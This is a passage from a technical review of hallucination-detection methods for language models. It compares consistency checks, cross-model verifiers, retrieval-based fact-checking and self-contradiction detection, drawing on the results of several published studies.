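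With GPT-3.5, rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on 500 questions about prime numbers, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on 500 questions about US senators. These tests were unusually easy because the correct answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. A detector could score almost perfectly as long as GPT-3.5 answered most of the reworded questions correctly.

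Zhang and colleagues also hand-labelled GPT-3.5's own answers to open questions, 250 from each of two datasets. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts to answer, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings. These gains are a better guide to what rewording can do, though GPT-3.5 is now an old model.

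### Asking a second model

Rewording the question doesn't reveal an error if the model gives the same wrong answer to every version. A cross-model check can catch the error if the second model, or verifier, doesn't share it.

Xue and colleagues compare ten samples from the original model with ten from the verifier in a second table. Combining the two tables improved detection, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model. However, if the original model has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, the cross-check adds about ten times the computation of the consistency check alone.

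To reduce this, they run the check in two stages. The first stage calculates the mean pairwise distance between the original model's samples. The system accepts the answer if the distance is below a lower threshold and flags it if the distance is above an upper threshold. Only answers in between go to the verifier.

If six of the ten replies about Teixeira give November 2020, three give November 2023 and one gives March 2019, the share of cells that match is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the distance is 0.54. This falls between thresholds of, say, 0.1 and 0.7, so the system sends the question to the verifier. If nine of the verifier's ten samples give November 2020 and one gives November 2023, the cross-model distance is 1 − (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.43. The system compares this with a third threshold to reach its verdict.

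If all ten original replies give November 2023, the distance is zero and the system accepts the date at the first stage. The verifier might produce the right date, but the system never runs it. The two-stage method therefore saves computation on exactly the errors for which a second model is most useful.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairings of five models on three datasets. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest average gain in AUROC was about 0.1 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Sending 40% to 49% of the questions to the verifier achieved 70% of the gain, but achieving 95% required sending most of them (72% to 87%). A weak verifier can also do harm. When Llama 2 13B checked Llama 3 70B, detection improved at first and then got worse as the verifier received more questions.

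The verifier also has to answer the question. In Zhang and colleagues' senator test, both verifiers refused many of the questions, and the smaller one, Falcon-7B, caught only 21% of the wrong answers. On the open questions, Guanaco-33B raised the AUROC to 0.88 on HotpotQA but reached only 0.73 on Natural Questions, where rewording with GPT-3.5 alone reached 0.77.

Tan and colleagues instead have a second model, the verifier, read the original model's answer, and they score that answer with a probe trained on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe on the original model. When training and testing used the same dataset, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method takes one pass through the verifier instead of ten or more generated answers, but it needs labelled training data and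 access to the internals of both models.

Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weighting gave no weight to the 7B model's hidden states. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a model with more factual knowledge, which isn't an option for someone already checking the strongest model available.

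### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A cross-model check fails when both models make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues argue that this is rare. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Later studies report much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions about Colombian law. The studies count different things, as the table shows.

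| Study | Type of question | Cases counted | Same wrong answer | Random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Open | All self-consistent errors by one model | 9.6% | Not applicable |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, Helm | Four options | Questions that both models got wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues, Hugging Face | Three to ten options | Questions that both models got wrong | 42% | 13% |
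| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Multiple choice | Models that got the same question wrong | 87% | Not given |

Tan and colleagues' figure is lower partly because their total includes questions that the second model answered correctly. Suppose that Qwen makes 100 self-consistent errors, and that Llama answers 70 of those questions correctly, gives varying answers to 15 and is consistently wrong on 15. If the two models give the same wrong answer to ten questions, the overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure, but it is a third of the 30 questions that both models got wrong and two thirds of the 15 on which both were consistently wrong.

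Multiple-choice questions also increase the overlap, because two models that are both wrong have only a few options to choose from. Some of the agreement may not reflect shared beliefs. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest common pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. But the pattern depended on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it can't account for much of the agreement among strong models.

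In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) use a measure closer to Tan and colleagues'. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five samples per question, and counted every pairing of samples in which at least one model was wrong. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they show four pairs of models, which gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of these pairings. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% falls inside this range, but it describes one pair of models, and another pair might overlap far more or far less.

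Pairs of models whose errors overlap least are hard to identify by the meaning of their answers, but patterns in the text help. Tieman and Markou estimated how alike two models are by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. They also corrected the error overlap for how attractive each wrong answer was to the other models. On this corrected scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When they sorted the pairs by how similar their answers were in meaning, the overlap barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. The uncorrected overlap matters more for a cross-model check, though, because a wrong answer that both models give passes the check even if many other models would also give it.

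Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common. Their most worrying result is that more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Tan and colleagues found that a larger verifier from another model family worked best. Both findings can hold because a strong verifier is right more often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to share the error of another strong model.

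Adding more models doesn't stop a consistency check from missing errors. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of fifteen models was right, but a majority vote was right for only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### "Never right" and "always the same wrong answer"

Kim and colleagues, a different team from Kim and Garg, sorted errors by whether they could get the model to answer correctly. In their October 2026 study, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, without access to sources. For each wrong answer, the researchers tried 30 rewordings of the question, several instructions and five sampling settings. An error was recoverable (which they call a "semantic illusion") if any combination produced the right answer, and persistent (a "confabulation") if none did and the model never expressed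 doubt. Of the errors, 62% were recoverable and 36% were persistent. In the other 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

An error can be persistent without being self-consistent, and vice versa. The error about 3691 wasn't persistent, because rewording the question produced the right answer, but resampling the original question would have given the same wrong answer nearly every time. The STARD10 error may well be persistent, but a consistency check should catch it easily because the answer keeps changing.

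Recoverable errors can also be very stable. For the typical recoverable error, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama on only 13%. A user who asks the question in its original wording, even ten times, may never see the right answer.

Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that detect errors by measuring uncertainty missed, on average, 34.2% of the persistent errors and 35.6% of the recoverable ones. These similar rates make sense if many persistent errors vary from one answer to the next. If persistent errors were mostly self-consistent, methods that look for variation should have missed far more of them.

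Another possible explanation is that averaging across all seven methods hides a large difference for consistency checks. Only three of the methods, including SelfCheckGPT, measure consistency between outputs. The others use hidden states or the doubt that a model expresses in words. Miss rates also varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The number of persistent errors that had the same meaning every time would settle the question, but Kim and colleagues don't report it.

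They then repeated the sorting, this time inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4% because the model expressed doubt about most of them. The seven detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained, while their miss rate for recoverable errors hardly changed, at 35.9%.

The detectors saw only the original question under both schemes, so they hadn't become worse. Inviting the model to decline changed which errors counted as persistent, leaving only those it still asserted. These are probably closer to self-consistent errors, which fits the higher miss rate. However, that rate is an average over a small group of errors, and miss rates varied even more between methods than before.

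The type of signal mattered here, as it did in Tan and colleagues' work. Methods that use hidden states caught more of the persistent errors than of the recoverable ones, while methods that rely on expressed doubt did worst on persistent errors.

### External knowledge and retrieval checks

A persistent error suggests that the model lacks the fact or can't access it, so supplying the fact from outside should help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 4% of the persistent errors they flagged and about 30% of the recoverable ones. Three methods that use external knowledge corrected more of the persistent errors they flagged, but still only about 20%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often wasn't what the model was missing.

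This is weak evidence about retrieval checks. One of the three methods transfers evidence from a large model to a small one, another comes from work on editing facts stored in a model, and the third comes from work on answers that miss the intention behind a question. None of them appears to take a finished claim, search for a document about it and compare the two. The 20% figure also measures how often a method produced the right answer, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

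None of the four groups (Tan, Kim, Xue and Zhang, each with colleagues) tested a retrieval check on self-consistent errors alone. A simple experiment would be to run a checker such as VeriScore on Tan and colleagues' two test sets and compare its scores. A retrieval check doesn't use the model's samples, so agreement among them can't directly cause it to miss an error. It could still do worse on self-consistent errors if the mistakes that models repeat are also common in the documents it finds.

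### Why a model repeats a mistake

Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, common misconceptions in the training data and biases introduced by later training, but tested neither. The other studies suggest more causes, and a different check would work best for each.

If a false statement appears often enough in the training text, a model can learn it as firmly as a true one. Developers train many models on similar text, so other models should repeat the false statement, and a cross-model check would miss it. The high overlap on multiple-choice questions fits this explanation. The 9.6% overlap in Tan and colleagues' data suggests that many self-consistent errors have another cause, although a larger model may have seen the correct version more often.

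Outdated training data can have the same effect. A model whose training data ends before an election may name the previous president every time, because that was the correct answer in everything it was trained on. Kim and colleagues list cut-off dates as one cause of persistent errors, and facts that the model learned poorly from its training data as another. Rewording the question can't supply the newer fact, but a current document or a model with a later cut-off date can.

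Fine-tuning may also make answers more uniform. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. The effect was stronger in models fine-tuned with RLHF, and changing the temperature or the prompt did not remove it. If the same holds for factual answers, fine-tuning could make a model repeat an uncertain guess without making the guess more accurate, so agreement between samples would be weaker evidence of truth. Comparing the same model's answers to the same factual questions before and after fine-tuning would test this.

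Some repeated errors come from the question itself. Kim and colleagues compare them to a well-known effect in people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Associations in a prompt can likewise lead a model to a wrong answer, even though it would answer another version of the question correctly. Zhang and colleagues' prime-number example shows the same pattern. Rewording the question may be enough to reveal such errors, without a second model or a source.

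## Which errors does a retrieval check miss?

A retrieval check can catch a wrong date that the model repeats in every sample, but only if the checker extracts the right claim, a suitable source exists, the search finds it, and the judge model reads it correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the check can label a false claim "supported" or "undecided".

### Claims that lose their context

A true sentence can fail a retrieval check if the extractor drops its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith defended government regulations. An extractor may shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If Smith has opposed regulation of healthcare, a search may find evidence against the short claim, although the original sentence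 is correct. Lost context can also hide an error. If an extractor drops the wrong date from the sentence about Glover Teixeira, the remaining claim, that he became an American citizen, is true and passes.

To measure the effect, Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of the extractors, Claimify, is their own, and another, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. For each extracted claim, a model wrote a version with all the missing context. The researchers then searched for evidence on each version separately and compared the verdicts. The table gives percentages, with Google as the search engine for the last two columns.

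| Extractor | Checkable details covered | Claims that pass only without the context | Claims that pass only with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| DnD | 92.2 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| SAFE | 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| VeriScore | 56.1 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

About 7% of claims passed only in the short form, so checking that form alone can miss an error. About 5% passed only in the full form, so the short form would have raised a false alarm. Lost context may not explain all of these cases, because a longer claim is harder to support and two separate searches can return different pages for reasons unrelated to the context.

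The first column shows a larger problem. VeriScore's claims left out 44% of the details a checker could have verified, and later steps can't detect errors in those details. The omissions are partly deliberate, since VeriScore extracts only claims that meet its strict definition. Claimify also skips some material. If it can't determine what "they", "the policy" and "next year" mean in "They will update the policy next year", it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

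The same problem arises when checking computer code. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with language models, includes questions that ask for code. A search for a single function call without the surrounding program can wrongly return "not found", so the benchmark gives its judge model the whole response.

### Evidence that is missing or hard to find

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced evidence through a retrieval system to find where it got lost. They checked 293 claims for which human annotators had recorded the correct labels and evidence. Of these, 100 came from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds deliberately tricky claims, and 100 from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

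The system checked each claim twice. In the easy condition, it searched a small store that held only evidence the annotators had used. In the hard condition, it searched all of Wikipedia (5.4 million pages) for the FEVER claims, and a separate archive of web documents for each AVeriTeC claim. The search matched passages by keyword and by meaning, returned up to 40 candidates, and passed at most eight to the judge. The table shows what happened to the evidence at each stage of the hard condition. For the two FEVER sets, "all the evidence" means one complete set of annotated sentences. For AVeriTeC, it means at least one passage from every web page the annotators cited.

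| | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with recorded evidence | 66 | 62 | 99 |
| All the evidence was in the collection | 66 | 62 | 39 |
| All the evidence was among the 40 candidates | 54 | 57 | 9 |
| All the evidence reached the judge | 54 | 55 | 6 |
| Accuracy on all claims, small store | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all claims, full collection | 62% | 57% | 36% |

On Wikipedia, where the evidence always existed, the system failed to deliver it for 19 of 128 claims (15%), and for 42 (33%) with keyword search alone. On AVeriTeC, 60 of the 99 claims had at least one cited page missing from the archive. The system still judged 23 of those 60 correctly, so other pages can sometimes replace a missing one. The AVeriTeC figures also count a page as found if any passage from it reached the judge, even an irrelevant one.

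Further searching recovered little of this evidence. One version let the judge model name a missing fact and search again, and another had it write a list of questions to look up. Neither completed the evidence for more than three additional claims in any dataset. An agent that chose its own searches was right on 54% of 714 new FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, compared with 56% for a single search, and used almost nine model calls per claim. ElementCheck's second search helped much more, but ElementCheck used a different model, different texts and a different measure, so it is unclear how much a second search usually helps.

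A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against some types of claim than others. It is good evidence that an academic reference is fake, because a real article usually leaves a record. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared references from ten models with existing records and counted those without a close enough match as fabricated. The fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though a few of these references may be real but poorly indexed. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence against a claim about, say, the political views of a minor nineteenth-century prince, because most such facts never reached the web.

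### Evidence about something else

A search can also return a page about the wrong person. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that people have described Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An extractor shortens it to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings instead of Stephen Miller, Trump's adviser. Both versions of the claim pass the check, but the evidence for the short one is irrelevant to the original sentence.

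In the tests, for 7% to 10% of claims, both the short and full versions passed, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the full one. Mistaken identity accounts for at most that share, because these cases also include evidence about the right person that leaves out a date or some other detail. The final label doesn't show the mismatch, so a reader has to open the source to notice it.

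Pages about the right subject can mislead a judge too. Annotators had marked 65 of Pavlíček and colleagues' Wikipedia claims "not enough information". The system gave 49 of them the same label when it searched the small stores, which held nothing about the subject of 39 of the 65. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it gave that label to only 14 and returned "supported" or "refuted" for 48 of the other 51. These claims accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy on Wikipedia. The judge probably treated related text as proof, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the new verdicts were justified, and the original annotators may have missed some evidence.

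### Sources that conflict or are wrong

Retrieval systems are poor at recognising when sources disagree. The AVeriTeC dataset has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on that label or on "not enough evidence". Their own single-search system correctly labelled only one of six claims with conflicting evidence when it searched the full archives. Six claims are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the competition scores.

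A judge also has to consider where a claim came from. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that the claim had started on a satirical or fake news site. The annotators marked each claim as refuted for that reason, but the judge left it undecided because the passages didn't discuss the event itself. A judge that ignores the origin of a claim could make a worse error if the search returned the satirical article, since the article's text would appear to support the claim.

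A retrieval check can also miss a mistake when someone has published a language model's wrong answer on a website, because a later search can find that page and count it as independent support. The risk is probably highest for self-consistent errors. If a model gives everyone the same wrong date, many pages could repeat it, whereas errors that vary between samples would produce pages that conflict.

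Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe a two-stage process in which machine-written pages first crowd out other search results, and low-quality or malicious text then enters through the same route. When they added deliberately harmful pages in controlled experiments, BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models suppressed more of it.

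Plenty of AI-written pages are already online. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI-written pages cited by AI search engines, reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 2,089 news websites with undisclosed AI-generated content. That count doesn't measure how often a checker passes a false claim because an AI-written page repeats it. Measuring that would require tracing the origin of each supporting page, which is difficult when publishers don't say how they wrote it.

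### Good evidence, wrong verdict

The judge model can give the wrong verdict even when it has the right passage. One claim in FEVER is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. Pavlíček and colleagues' system found the Wikipedia sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge model's written reasoning was that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because no passage supported this verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information". This stopped the false claim from passing, but the correct verdict was "refuted".

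With the small stores, the judge received all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 56 of those 226 wrong, about a quarter. In 33 of the 56, it left a claim undecided that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge itself left 15 of these claims undecided, and automatic rules overruled a "supported" or "refuted" verdict on the other 18.

The judge sometimes abstained because it read too literally. For example, it did not conclude that calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film refutes the claim that it is a horror film. In other cases, it didn't do a simple calculation, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage.

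The worst rule was meant for claims about what someone had said. Words such as "declared" triggered it, and a second model call then checked whether the evidence established who said what and when. The rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It reviewed the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" because the program took "states" for a verb. This is a fault in one system, and Pavlíček and colleagues found it only because they recorded the verdicts before and after the rules ran.

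Most of these mistakes did not turn a false claim into a supported one. Of the 66 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had marked as refuted, the system refuted 42 and left 19 undecided, so it passed at most five. VeriScore would label the 19 undecided claims "unsupported" and so still flag them, but a reader who takes "undecided" to mean "probably fine" would miss them.

A larger judge model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate test, ten models from eight families read the same evidence and left between 8% and 38% of the supported or refuted claims undecided. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had the lowest rate, 8%, while one with 122 billion left 13% undecided. Eight of the ten models sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own assessment of every relevant passage. Nobody checked whether the evidence was complete, so some of the undecided verdicts may have been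 reasonable.

A retrieval check can also give different verdicts on the same claim and evidence, so a single "supported" label is less certain than it looks. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to the judge a second time, with randomness switched off, 20 verdicts changed.

These rates come from one small model and from claims the researchers had also used while developing the system, so they are not a guide to how often a frontier model makes mistakes when it searches the live web. *HalluHard* comes closer by testing GPT and Claude models with their own web search, but it leaves out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links Gemini's search returned. Models that search for themselves can also ignore what they find, a problem that *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines.

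### Contradictions that sources leave open

If no source settles a claim, asking the model again can still reveal a problem. The main evidence comes from *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023). Its consistency check needs only one further sentence for each fact and relies on the principle that two contradictory statements can't both be true.

In one of their examples, ChatGPT described William T. Freeman, a computer scientist at MIT, and wrote that he was born in the United States on 15 August 1955. A small program extracted the subject, relation and object from that sentence, then removed the object to leave "(He; was born; _)". The researchers gave ChatGPT the start of the description and asked for a next sentence that filled the gap, and it wrote that Freeman was born in 1960. An analysing model, also ChatGPT in this case, read both sentences, explained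 whether they conflicted and answered yes or no.

The prompt has to restrict the subject without revealing the original answer. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue the description, they found contradictions for only 5.1% of sentences, often because the new sentence was about something else. Asking it to rephrase the original sentence yielded only 0.2%, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. The fill-in prompt yielded 17.7%. The rate therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a better prompt might reveal more contradictions.

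The main test covered 30 subjects with Wikipedia articles, including Homer Simpson, a constellation and an Indonesian stadium. Four models each wrote three descriptions of every subject. Three of the researchers then labelled the sentence pairs by hand, with two judging each pair, and looked for sources that could settle the contradictions.

| Model | Sentences with a contradiction | Contradictions that online text could not settle |
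|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% |

Together, the two percentages mean that roughly 6% of all ChatGPT sentences contained a contradiction that no available text could resolve. At best, a retrieval check would have left those facts undecided, while the second sentence showed that the model's answers were not stable.

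The human labels in the table are more reliable than the automatic check. When ChatGPT checked its own sentence pairs, it found 83% of the contradictions, and 84% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. GPT-4 found only 66% of the contradictions in its own pairs, partly because the differences between its sentences were subtler.

### How far the annotators searched

The annotators started with the Wikipedia articles on everything named in the two sentences, then read articles on related subjects mentioned there. If an article in another language had more information, they read it through Google Translate. If Wikipedia wasn't enough, they searched the web for the names and relationships in the sentences. They considered only text because retrieval systems of the time could not use images or files.

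This search was more thorough than those most automatic checkers make. A checker that reads ten snippets from one query would probably have left more than 35.2% of the contradictions unresolved. The figure would probably also have been higher for subjects without a Wikipedia article.

Current tools might lower the 35.2% share of unresolved contradictions found for ChatGPT in 2023. They can run many searches, read long documents in several languages and extract text from scanned pages, and more text is now online. But better search can't find a fact that nobody has published. The share also depends on the kind of error. Vicuna, the weakest model, had the lowest share because it often got basic facts wrong, and those are easy to look up. A current model that gets the basic facts right may contradict itself mostly about obscure details, so the share today could be higher or lower. Mündler and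 colleagues published their data, so someone could search for the same pairs again with a current system.

It is also unclear whether one of their examples is a contradiction. Llama 2 wrote that Prince Albert of Saxe-Altenburg was known for his conservative views and his support for the Austrian monarchy, then in a second sentence that he was known for liberal policies and support for the arts. The annotators found no text that settled the matter. But a prince could hold conservative views and still introduce some liberal policies, so the sentences could both be true. At least one of two statements is guaranteed to be false only if they exclude each other, as two different birth years for the same person do.

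### Which sentence is wrong?

A contradiction shows that at least one sentence is false, but not which one. ChatGPT gave Freeman's birth year as both 1955 and 1960, and both were wrong. His Wikipedia article gives 1957.

Mündler and colleagues report that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. This figure is probably too high, because the annotators marked a sentence as false if they could find no text to support it. If they always followed that rule, they counted both sentences as false in every contradiction they could not settle, which would account for 35.2 of the 63.1 percentage points. The annotators would have found relevant text and still concluded that both sentences were false in only about 28% of the contradictions.

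Without a source, the safest repair is to delete the disputed detail. The system asks the analysing model to remove whatever conflicts and keep the rest. In the sentence about Freeman, only his birth in the United States remains. Over several rounds, this removed 76% to 90% of the contradictions, depending on which model had written the text.

Deletion can also remove correct information. Vicuna generated a correct sentence stating that the television series *Black Mirror* started on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, then a false one stating that it started on Netflix in 2011. The repaired text kept the move to Netflix but dropped the information about Channel 4. A retrieval check could have kept the first sentence and rejected the second, and in Freeman's case it could have supplied the right year.

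### Contradictions in answers based on retrieved text

Giving a model retrieved text before it answers reduces contradictions but doesn't eliminate them. Mündler and colleagues tested this with 1,500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions. The model that looked for contradictions also received the retrieved text, and the researchers checked every flagged pair by hand.

| Model | Flagged without retrieval | Flagged with retrieval | Flagged pairs with retrieval that were real contradictions |
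|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.2% | 12.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 38.0% | 21.5% | 74.2% |

After allowing for false alarms, at least 10.6% of ChatGPT's answers and 16.0% of Llama 2's still led to a contradiction. The method retrieves text only for some questions, so a few of these answers may have been written without any. When the researchers read the cases, they found that contradictions often arose because the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the fact needed to answer the question. The models then guessed, and their guesses changed when they answered again.

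## How far do the two checks catch the same errors?

A consistency check misses errors that a model repeats. A retrieval check misses errors when the search fails or the judge model misreads the retrieved text. Because these causes differ, the two checks should often fail on different claims. They can also fail together, such as when the source contains the same mistake as the model. Few researchers have run both checks on the same answers, which is necessary to measure how often this happens.

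### The same scoring method with samples or with a source

Manakul and colleagues tested all five versions of SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3's samples, and again with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the samples. For each version, the table gives the result with the samples first and the result with the paragraph second. The last column is the correlation with human scores for whole passages, and the other columns are areas under the precision-recall curve. The column for invented sentences leaves out the 32 passages that GPT-3 made up completely.

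| Version | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding entirely invented sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 93.4 / 93.6 | 53.2 / 65.3 | 67.1 / 73.1 | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| Entailment | 92.5 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 48.1 | 66.1 / 71.6 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 / 84.2 | 40.1 / 45.4 | 48.1 / 52.0 | 0.61 / 0.57 |
| Most similar sentence | 82.0 / 81.3 | 46.0 / 40.6 | 44.2 / 49.2 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
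| Rarest word | 85.6 / 80.4 | 41.0 / 31.5 | 58.5 / 40.5 | 0.65 / 0.29 |

The samples did about as well as the source paragraph at finding inaccurate sentences in general, except with the rarest-word version. The source paragraph helped more with the harder tasks. It made the prompting version 12 points better at finding invented sentences in partly sound passages, and it made four of the five versions 4 to 6 points better at recognising accurate sentences.

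The rarest-word version got worse on every measure. Manakul and colleagues explain that one paragraph, unlike twenty samples, contains too little text to estimate how common each word is. The drop therefore comes from the scoring method and is not evidence against using a source.

The two comparisons could have similar totals but catch different sentences. If each catches 80 of 100 inaccurate sentences, they may miss the same 20 or a different 20 each. Manakul and colleagues report only the totals, but they released the labelled sentences, so someone could count the overlap.

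Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2024), in *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation*, measured how closely the two kinds of score correlate. For each of 500 people, BLOOMZ-mt, an open multilingual model, wrote five short biographies in each of 19 languages. An entailment model compared every biography with the person's full Wikipedia article and with the other biographies of that person.

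In English, the two support scores had a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was similar in Chinese (0.56) and French (0.52), lower in Vietnamese (0.35) and close to zero in Korean (0.05). The Korean result is weak evidence about the checks, because BLOOMZ-mt's Korean biographies averaged only two tokens.

A correlation of 0.55 means either score accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The scores are clearly related, but one can't replace the other. The true relationship may be weaker, because the same entailment model made both comparisons. If that model is lenient towards vague sentences, for example, it will give them higher scores on both checks.

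The researchers also scored how much of each biography the comparison text neither supported nor contradicted. For this score, the English correlation was only 0.19. Claims that Wikipedia doesn't address often do appear in the other samples, so a consistency check poorly predicts which claims a retrieval check will leave undecided.

### UniFact

Su and colleagues built UniFact, a test framework that runs both kinds of check on the same answers and scores the checks against the same labels. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B each answered 500 questions from six sets. Three sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) mostly ask for a single fact. Two sets, from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, ask for comparisons, such as which of two bands formed first. The last set has "bridge" questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model needs one fact to find the next. Answers could be up to 30 tokens long,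 and the methods that compare samples received five more answers to each question.

The four retrieval methods all searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 100 words each with the keyword method BM25 and kept the top three. They differed in the search query, which was either the question alone or the question and answer together, and in the model that read the passages and judged the answer. One judge was Qwen2.5 32B, prompted to rate the answer from 0 (reliable) to 1 (severe hallucination). The other was BERT, a much smaller language model that Su and colleagues trained as a classifier for this task.

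Qwen2.5 32B also produced the labels, but for that job it had the known answer and passages known to be relevant. Four students checked 1,602 of the labels. They agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others, so errors in the labels probably had little effect on the results.

Su and colleagues conclude that neither kind of check is better overall. A method without a source had the highest AUROC on four of the six sets for Llama's answers and on three of the six for Qwen's. However, only seven of the thirteen methods without a source compare samples: four versions of SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, and SEU and SINdex, which compare lists of numbers representing each answer's meaning. The other six use token probabilities, hidden states or self-evaluation, and they account for five of the seven times a method without a source came first.

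The next table gives the best AUROC from the seven methods that compare samples and the best from the four retrieval methods. It leaves out all other methods.

| Question set | Llama, consistency | Llama, retrieval | Qwen, consistency | Qwen, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| PopQA | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
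| HotpotQA comparisons | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA comparisons | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA bridge | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Retrieval leads in ten of the twelve comparisons. Some gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, which could easily be chance with 500 questions, but the gaps on PopQA are much too large to be chance.

Much of retrieval's lead comes from training. Su and colleagues trained the BERT judges on other answers that UniFact had labelled, but none of the seven consistency methods had this training. Without the BERT judges, retrieval leads in six of the twelve comparisons, one for Llama and five for Qwen.

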